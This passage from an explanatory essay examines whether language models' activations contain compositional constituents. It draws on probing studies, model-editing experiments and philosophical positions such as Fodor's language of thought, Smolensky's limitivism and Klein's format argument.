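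Models can also behave as if phrases are units. In *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation* (2024), people and ChatGPT were shown one example of a sentence with a phrase deleted and then had to shorten another sentence in the same way. Both deleted complete grammatical phrases more often than chance, in English and in Chinese, and four other language models gave similar results. A simple recurrent network with access to the properties and positions of the words did no better than chance after one example. The language models' deletions suggest that they group words into phrases, but don't show where in the model those phrases are represented.

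### Adjectives and nouns

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared what models represent with what they answer. They used three tasks:

- **Adding an adjective.** "The runner set a new record" implies that the runner set a record, but "The alleged thief was arrested" doesn't imply that a thief was arrested.
- **Moving to a broader category.** A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant isn't a small animal.
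- **Compound words.** A trenchcoat is a coat, but a turncoat isn't.

Dhar and colleagues tested four families of models, each with a basic version, one trained to follow instructions, and a larger one. On the first task, the basic version of Qwen2.5-Coder scored 77.6 out of 100, the instruction-trained version 20.9, and the larger version 12.6. Yet linear probes on every model's activations predicted the right answers to the first two tasks better than chance, and a comparison of activations did the same for the compound words. They conclude that models reliably encode compositional structure but often fail to use it.

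Both halves of this conclusion should be treated with caution. The right answer to the first two tasks depends largely on the adjective, so a probe that learned to tell words like "alleged" from words like "new", or "small" from "red", would do well. Its success would not show that the model had combined the adjective with the noun.

The models' scores are also hard to interpret, because five of the twelve models probably gave the same answer every time on the second task. All five scored exactly 33.33 on weighted F1, which averages how well a model identifies the "yes" cases and the "no" cases. If half the right answers are "yes", a model that always outputs "yes" scores two-thirds on those and zero on the rest, which averages to 33.33.

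Something similar may have happened on the first task, where three models from different families all scored 78.49. If 85 per cent of the items have the same answer, a model that always gives that answer scores about 78, and one that always gives the other scores about 4. A switch from one default answer to the other could therefore look like a collapse in understanding. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the models use the information that the probes found.

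### How a structured code can fail

Vectors can follow a regular pattern even if nothing in the network can extend it. Word2vec, a small network that learns one vector per word, is a simple example. Tenenbaum and McCoy recount in *Additive Analogies Reveal Compositional Structure in Neural Network Weights* that subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

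Suppose Word2vec's vectors are man (0, 1), woman (0, 3), king (4, 1), queen (4, 3) and duke (2, 1). The step from "man" to "woman" is (0, 2), the same as from "king" to "queen", so "duchess" should be (2, 3). But Word2vec stores its vectors in a table with one row per word, and "duchess" has no row if it never appeared in the training text. A researcher who has noticed the pattern can calculate the missing vector, but Word2vec only looks up rows. The pattern arose because the uses of "king" and "queen" differ in much the same way as those of "man" and "woman", and Word2vec learned each row from that usage.

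Unlike this table, a transformer computes the activation for a sentence instead of looking it up, so there is a stronger case that it computes with the parts. But it may have learned the contribution of each familiar filler-slot pair separately, and those contributions may follow a regular pattern only because the training text does. The formula in the last section correctly predicted pairs that weren't used to fit it, but the language models' training text had included those words in both positions. A better test would keep a word out of one position throughout a model's training and then check whether the model's own activation for the new pair fits the pattern.

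Even if a network produces the right code for a new combination, a later step may mishandle it. For example, a network might be trained to add two numbers, each 0 or 1, and store each in its own entry of the activation. Its training examples are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), with the answers 0, 1 and 1. A later step that simply outputs the larger number gets all three right. Given (1, 1), it outputs 1 instead of 2, although the activation contains both numbers in the right places. A probe would still find a perfectly compositional code, and an intervention that changed (1, 0) to (0, 0) would change the output from 1 to 0, as expected.

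Vegner and colleagues describe a real case like this one. In 2024 Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer on problems that combined hidden variables in different ways. They could read the variables from its activations, but the transformer failed on new kinds of combination. It succeeded only after they added a second network that took the decoded variables as its input. The sparse autoencoders that failed on new combinations show a related problem in a tool outside the network, since the activations may contain the parts in a form that the autoencoder hasn't learned to use.

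Learning speed can also be evidence of whether a network computes with the parts. If a sentence has k slots and each can hold any of ten words, a systematic learner needs experience with about 10 × k word-slot pairs, while a learner that treats each sentence separately needs 10ᵏ sentences. For four slots, that is 40 pairs compared with 10,000 sentences. Vegner and colleagues cite a study of image-generating networks in which the number of training steps grew exponentially with the number of ways a new combination differed from familiar ones. This suggests that the networks had learned to combine some concepts but not concepts in general.

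### Direct answers and holism

If a model goes directly from *Cape Fear* to 1942, the birth year of the film's director, and no part of the activation appears to stand for Scorsese, this might seem to support the holistic hypothesis, since the answer comes from the activation's effects. Khandelwal and Pavlick call this route "memorization" in their discussion, but they didn't test how well it generalises.

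A memorised link fits holism poorly, because holism says that content depends on a wide web of connections. Suppose researchers retrain the model to say that Scorsese was born in 1950. If the model finds the birth year of *Cape Fear*'s director by first identifying Scorsese, that answer should change to 1950 too. A holist should also expect some change, since the two beliefs are closely connected. But if the model has only stored a link from the title to the year, it will still answer 1942. Like the alarm that goes off when cats chase dogs, such a link has neither parts nor a wide web of connections.

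The linear formulas suggest that some direct answers involve more than separate links. A formula fitted to 100 examples can work on others only if the vectors for inputs and answers have related arrangements. That suits a holist like Churchland, for whom an activation's position relative to others gives it its meaning. It also suits a compositional explanation. If one matrix A turns films into directors and another matrix B turns directors into birth years, then

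B(Ax) = (BA)x,

and a network that has learned the single matrix BA gets the same answer for every film without ever computing the director, Ax. The difference would show in what else the network can do. One that keeps A and B separate can also use A to find the director's birthplace, while one with only BA has to learn that relation from the beginning.

Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that training determines which relations a model treats as basic, and that it computes the rest through intermediate steps. People may do something similar when they understand "kicked the bucket" as a whole but work out "kicked the ladder" from its words. On this view, a model that answers without intermediate steps treats "birth year of the director" as one relation. The activation that leads to the answer could still have separate parts for that relation and for the film, and replacing *Cape Fear* with another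 title would test this.

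## Whether the structure found is the structure of thought

Fodor held that people think in a language of thought, a system of mental symbols that combine like words in a sentence and lead to other thoughts because of how they are arranged. A network's activations could have recoverable parts without working this way. Many philosophers now apply the standard from *The Best Game in Town*, a 2022 survey of psychological research by Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, which lists six marks of a language of thought.

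| Mark | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | Separate parts that are either present or absent | A thought contains the concept *cat* or it doesn't |
| Filler-slot independence | Fillers and slots that don't depend on each other | *Cat* is the same concept whether cats chase or flee |
| Predicate-argument structure | Predicates that apply to arguments | *Chase* applies to cats and dogs, in that order |
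| Logical operators | Symbols such as "not", "and", "or", "if" and "all" | Cats do not chase dogs |
| Inferential promiscuity | Thoughts that can serve as premises on any topic | "Cats chase dogs" can help decide where to build a fence |
| Abstract conceptual content | Content that doesn't depend on one of the senses | *Cat* applies to a cat one sees, hears or reads about |

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues think these properties tend to occur together, so a system can lack one of them and still have a language of thought. They conclude that language-of-thought formats are common in human and animal minds.

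### The six marks in networks

The best evidence for separate constituents comes from the edits to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, which usually replaced or moved one word's contribution without changing the others. There is less evidence that the parts are discrete. A printed letter is either an A or a B, with nothing in between, but researchers can mix two binding tags, and models confuse neighbouring items in long lists. Words may be more discrete than the tags that arrange them. One could test this by moving an activation gradually from "cats" to "horses" and checking whether the model's answers switch at one point or become confused on the way.

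The symbolic formula supports filler-slot independence, since it correctly predicted activations for words in slots they never occupied in the fitting data. The behavioural evidence is mixed. McCoy and colleagues cite networks that were trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject and often made errors when it was an object. But Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that standard transformers are now almost perfect at using known words in new places within familiar structures. The same transformers failed almost completely at new structures, such as a prepositional phrase attached to the subject when the training sentences attached such phrases only to objects. Results also depend heavily on details of design and training. Millière lists cases where small changes raised scores from 35 to 80 per cent on COGS, a benchmark that turns sentences into logical formulas,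 and from 20 to 100 per cent on a test of longer versions of commands like "jump opposite left".

To represent predicate-argument structure, a network has to record, for example, who chases whom. GPT-OSS tracks which noun an adjective describes, and other models can distinguish a person's birthplace from their home. Nobody has yet found a representation of the chaser's role that stays the same in active and passive sentences.

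The evidence on logical operators is thin. Models combine the truth values of two statements joined by "and" roughly as logic requires. The results for negation are worse. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to recognise true statements, then tested them on the negations of those statements. The probes scored below chance, as they would if they ignored "not". Such a probe would get every negated statement wrong, classifying "Paris is not in France" as true and "Paris is not in Italy" as false. The fault may lie with the probes rather than the models. For "if" and "all", the symbolic formula fits GPT-OSS's activations for syllogisms, but an activation can record the word "all" without containing anything that works as an operator.

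Inferential promiscuity requires that a model can use what it represents in any inference. Some evidence suggests that language models form a circuit for syllogisms that works on any topic, but knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it. For instance, a model might reject the valid argument "All metal things float; anchors are metal; therefore anchors float" because it has learned that anchors sink. Another finding that counts against promiscuity is that transformers may have to store a fact twice to use it in both steps of a question.

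The last mark is hard to apply to a model trained only on text, which has no senses to abstract from. A fairer test is whether its activations abstract from wording. Some appear to, since propositional probes fitted to simple English sentences recovered many of the same facts from Spanish stories. The activations at full stops mainly encode which word came where, and seem to abstract from wording much less.

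Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, objects to using the language-of-thought hypothesis as the standard. Lupyan argues that its discrete constituents, filler-slot independence and logical operators lead to predictions that fit human thinking poorly, and that it describes how people ought to think. Research on reasoning gives this some support. People are more likely to accept an invalid syllogism if they believe its conclusion, and they find it easier to check a rule about underage drinking than a rule with the same logical form about letters and numbers. Language models show both effects, and they are less confident on the problems that take people longer.

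Similar errors in networks and people don't prove a similar format, since familiar content can mislead very different systems. But because people's beliefs also interfere with their logic, such interference in a network doesn't by itself show that it thinks differently from people. Millière and Buckner similarly argue that whether Lake and Baroni's meta-learning network answers Fodor and Pylyshyn depends on whether the aim is to match an ideal symbol system, which never fails, or people, who sometimes do.

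### Loose description, implementation or approximation

Eliminativists hold that symbols only loosely describe what neural networks do, both in machines and in brains. James McClelland and colleagues, for example, called symbolic theories "occasionally useful but often misleading". The strongest argument for this view is that the best systems in language, mathematics and programming are networks with no built-in symbols.

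McCoy and colleagues answer that a network designed without symbols can still acquire them in training. If a symbolic formula can replace an activation and predict the effects of edits, it describes something the network uses. An eliminativist can reply that the formula has succeeded only with lists, problems and sentences built from templates, while much of ordinary language is graded and irregular. McCoy and colleagues partly agree. They see reasons to think that a network's departures from the formula are more than noise and help the network combine strict rules with fuzzy statistical patterns.

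Implementationalists, including Fodor and Pylyshyn, hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only by containing one. They can point out that, as their view predicts, researchers have found constituents in successful networks that nobody designed to have them. The main objection is that these constituents are inexact. Replacing a symbol in a true symbol system would always have the right effect, but the edits to GPT-OSS worked about 90 per cent of the time.

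McCoy and colleagues therefore defend limitivism, Smolensky's view that networks only approximate symbol systems. On this view, implementationalists are right that symbols belong in the theory, but an exact symbolic account of the network would be false.

The failed edits are weaker evidence for limitivism than they seem. An edit can fail because the network handles its symbols imprecisely or because the researchers' formula is slightly wrong. If GPT-OSS had exact slots that distinguish a main clause from a relative clause, and the formula lacked them, some edits would fail even though the network was a perfect symbol system. A decoder sometimes works better with the formula's vectors than with real activations, which is stronger, though not conclusive, evidence of imprecision in the network.

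McCoy and colleagues also leave open whether the limit they mean is unlimited training, unlimited size, perfect numerical precision or the absence of noise. Until someone specifies which, limitivism makes few predictions. If the limit is size, for instance, the same edits should succeed more often in larger models.

Even an exact implementation might matter more than "mere implementation" suggests. A symbol system built from a network might keep working when parts are damaged, and it can learn through many small adjustments, which a system of discrete symbols can't do in the same way. The experiments also bear on Fodor's view that the language of thought is innate, because these networks almost certainly began without symbols, so symbol-like structure can come from learning. But they learned from text written by people, who may already think in symbols, and they needed far more of it than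 a child hears.

### Fuzzy binding

Millière argues that a network can have structure without implementing a classical system. The structure can come from derivation, in which a function takes the vectors for "red" and "cube" and returns a vector for a red cube that need not contain either original vector. This resembles van Gelder's functional structure.

In the abstract of a talk at the Australian National University, Millière proposes that attention combines representations through "fuzzy variable binding". A program binds a variable when it sets x to 7, and it gets exactly 7 when it later looks up x. Attention can do this approximately. Suppose a network looks up the chaser in a sentence about cats and dogs, and its query matches "cats" with a score of 2 and "dogs" with a score of 1. Softmax converts these scores into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the value vectors for "cats" and "dogs"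 are (1, 2) and (2, −1), attention returns about (1.27, 1.19), a blend of both. With scores of 10 and 5, the weights are 0.993 and 0.007, and the result is about (1.01, 1.98), almost exactly the vector for "cats". The larger the difference between the scores, the more closely attention resembles a program's lookup.

Millière's difficulty is explaining how a derived vector differs from one with constituents. If later layers can't recover "red" from the vector for a red cube, its content may still depend on its parts, but the network can't apply a rule about red things to it. If they can recover "red", the vector has constituents in Smolensky's broad sense. Millière's slides on derivation conclude that compositionality doesn't require constituent structure, but the abstract describes computations over representations that have it. In both, Millière denies that networks need the discrete symbols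 of a classical system.

### Lists, trees and mixed formats

Klein (2025), in *What Do Language Models Model?*, distinguishes formats as a programmer would, by which operations they allow and what those operations leave unchanged. Sets are sublinear because they have no order, and so can't be sorted. Lists, which put every item in a single order, are linear. Trees and graphs are supralinear because they have more structure than a single order can provide. Following a tradition that goes back to Noam Chomsky's work in the 1950s, Klein takes human language to require supralinear formats, and argues that transformers support linear ones at best.

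The argument relies on properties of the transformer that hold regardless of what it has learned. For example, attention by itself treats the tokens as a set. If we shuffle them, each token gets the same result, only in a new place. Order matters only because designers add information about positions or prevent tokens from attending to later ones, and neither method gives the tokens a tree structure.

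Klein accepts that programmers can build complex formats out of simple ones. For example, two tables, one of nodes and one of links, can serve as a graph if procedures maintain them so that adding a link also adds any missing node. Without such procedures, the tables, like a photograph of a graph, carry the same information as a graph but don't work like one. So Klein grants that transformers represent the structure of sentences but denies that their representations have that structure.

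The best reply is that training could supply the missing procedures. A nested tensor product code stores a tree in one vector, and a transformer's matrices can unbind it. The edits to GPT-OSS also suggest that its activations record more than a list, since moving an adjective worked reliably only when the edit fitted the sentence's grammar. Klein's examples come from OpenAI's first GPT model, and Klein archived the paper as an unfinished draft but stood by its general argument. But a system that represents sentences as trees should be able to attach a familiar phrase in a new place, and standard transformers have often failed to do this.

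Mallory doubts that a network uses only one representational format. The number that identifies the token "cat" is arbitrary, so tokens with nearby numbers need not have related meanings. Directions in activation space can stand for features, and distances between activations can mirror relations between things in the world. But a relation between two activations represents something only if the network has an operation that uses it. Attention provides one, because the dot product of a query and a key depends on how the two vectors are related. Mallory thinks this gives transformers an advantage over recurrent networks, which compress their input into one vector and have no operation for comparing the vectors of different words.

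A theory that allows many formats could be made to fit almost any result, but requiring that an operation use each format limits this. Comparing vectors is one way to use structure, but the recurrent networks that reversed lists relied on letters and positions inside a single vector. If Mallory is right, Klein's question needs a separate answer for each operation in a transformer, since one operation might treat the activations as a set while another unbinds a tree from a single vector.

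### Rules that apply whatever the content

Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, argues that how a system processes representations marks a deeper difference than how it builds them. A content-specific step leads to true or probably true results only because of what its particular input and output represent. For example, moving from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" works because dogs bark, which doesn't help with reasoning about parrots. But the step from "All meerkats are skittish" and "Oleg is a meerkat" to "Oleg is skittish" works equally well for inferring that a man is mortal because all men are. People use concepts in both kinds of step.

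Structured representations don't guarantee general rules. A network might represent "cats chase dogs" with perfect constituents, yet have learned a link to "dogs run away" from that one thought only. Conversely, a system can store past situations as unstructured vectors and apply the same similarity calculation to all of them. Shea's distinction concerns whole patterns of activation, so a network's reasoning isn't general just because the network, like every other, multiplies numbers by weights in the same way whatever they represent.

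In 2021 Shea thought that most steps between layers were content-specific, with possible exceptions in transformers. There is now better evidence of general steps in small networks. Tang and colleagues' circuit worked for any symbols and colours. Millière and Buckner also describe a transformer that Wu and colleagues trained to follow chains of assignments in programs, such as finding b when a = 5 and b = a. The transformer first learned shallow rules for particular cases, and later a general method that used its activations as addressable memory.

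Some operations fall between Shea's two categories. For example, a single matrix might turn the vectors for films into the vectors for their directors' birth years. It does the same thing to every film, so its success with one film is evidence of how it will do on the next. But the results are correct only because the inputs represent films and the outputs represent years, so the matrix is still content-specific by Shea's definition. Finding one operation that handles many inputs is therefore not enough to show that a network has a rule of logic.

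### Tacit knowledge

In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a test for whether a system knows a rule that it doesn't store as a statement. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies this test to language models. A program with "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" in its database knows this explicitly. A system that only gives the right answers may have memorised each answer separately. Between these two cases, a system has tacit knowledge if a single internal mechanism explains all the answers that depend on the same fact. Davies calls this causal systematicity. Changing that mechanism should change all those answers, whereas changing one memorised answer would not affect the others.

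Budding's main evidence is a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early open language model. They edited weights in a middle layer to change a fact the model gave, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. The model usually gave the new answer to paraphrased prompts too, and most of its unrelated answers stayed the same. After an edit that placed the tower in Berlin, the model described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. But Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well as edits where Meng and colleagues' method had located the fact. One edit can therefore change many answers, but the edited weights may not be what produced the original answers.

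Davies thought that networks would fail the test because it requires all inputs about one thing to share a property that triggers the common mechanism, and a network represents "coffee" differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding relaxes this requirement and asks only that inputs with similar meanings have nearby vectors. That seems too weak, because "The tower is in Paris" and "The tower is not in Paris" may also be close together, although the network has to treat them differently. The change may also be unnecessary, because two activations can differ as wholes and still share a component. A shared component for "coffee" would be the kind of property Davies asked for.

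Whether causal systematicity is evidence of constituents depends on which answers we group together. If a model uses the same mechanism to answer every question about the Eiffel Tower's location, it stores that fact once, but it could store it in a state that has no parts. A mechanism shared by all sentences in which cats do the chasing would be much closer to a constituent. The edits by McCoy and colleagues provide this second kind of evidence, since they subtract the same vector for a word in a given slot whatever the other words are.

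### Association between structured thoughts

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, argue that structured representations would not be enough for inference. They draw on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, on which a step between thoughts is an inference only if it follows a rule built into the system and the rule applies because of the thoughts' structure. Suppose Ann believes that cats chase dogs and that if cats chase dogs, dogs run. She concludes that dogs run, using a rule that would work for any two statements connected in this way. For Ben, the thought that cats chase dogs simply brings to mind the thought that dogs run. Both have structured thoughts, but only Ann reaches the thought that dogs run because of that structure. Chalmers similarly distinguishes having structured representations from computing over them.

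Gottlieb and colleagues classify the steps that language models take by what can change them. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk may feel sick at the smell even after learning that poison was to blame. Repeatedly presenting the smell without the sickness (extinction) or pairing it with something pleasant (counterconditioning) breaks such an association, but reasons do not. They regard further training on text as extinction and training on human ratings as a form of counterconditioning.

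Gottlieb and colleagues argue that even telling a model something in conversation does not give it a reason. They argue that a model can act only on reasons it believes, and that its beliefs depend on its weights, which conversation does not change. They conclude that if language models think at all, they probably do so only by association.

The claim about beliefs is the weakest step. Gottlieb and colleagues count momentary judgments as thoughts, along with lasting beliefs. When a model reads that Greg is a nurse, it records this in its activations and uses it to answer questions. It is unclear why such a record couldn't serve as a reason while the conversation lasts. Gottlieb and colleagues also grant that learning from examples in a prompt doesn't look much like association.

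The way a step was learned also doesn't have to determine how it works. Tang and colleagues' transformer learned its circuit through the gradual weight adjustment that Gottlieb and colleagues compare to conditioning, yet the circuit applies the same procedure to any symbols in the prompt. These objections don't undermine Gottlieb and colleagues' point about structure. To show that a model makes inferences, researchers still have to find constituents and show that a general rule responds to their arrangement.

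### Disagreements about facts and about the word "constituent"

In their survey, Millière and Buckner conclude that transformers can learn systematic computations over vectors with hidden compositional structure. They say it is still debated whether this amounts to a classical architecture with the characteristic features of a language of thought.

Part of that debate is about facts. Gottlieb and colleagues cite evidence that transformers don't bind variables, while Wu and colleagues found a transformer that does. Both could be correct, because Wu and colleagues trained their network on a task that requires binding, and nobody knows how much of the ordinary reasoning in large models uses it. Another factual question is whether a model that has learned to handle clauses can do so at depths or in positions absent from its training. On Klein's view, the model should struggle once word order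 no longer reveals the structure. If activations approximate nested symbols, errors should instead accumulate gradually with depth.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same measurements. Suppose researchers can recover "cats" from the activation for "cats chase dogs", and replacing it with "horses" produces the right answers nine times out of ten. McCoy and colleagues would say that the network approximately realises a constituent. *The Best Game in Town* would also require "cats" to be discrete. Fodor and McLaughlin would deny that it is a constituent unless it is present whenever the whole is. Millière could accept their definition of "constituent" and still call the activation compositional. Klein would ask whether the network's own operations, and not just the researchers', reliably recover "cats". Further experiments could answer Klein's question and test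 whether the parts are discrete, but they couldn't decide between Fodor's definition of a constituent and Smolensky's.
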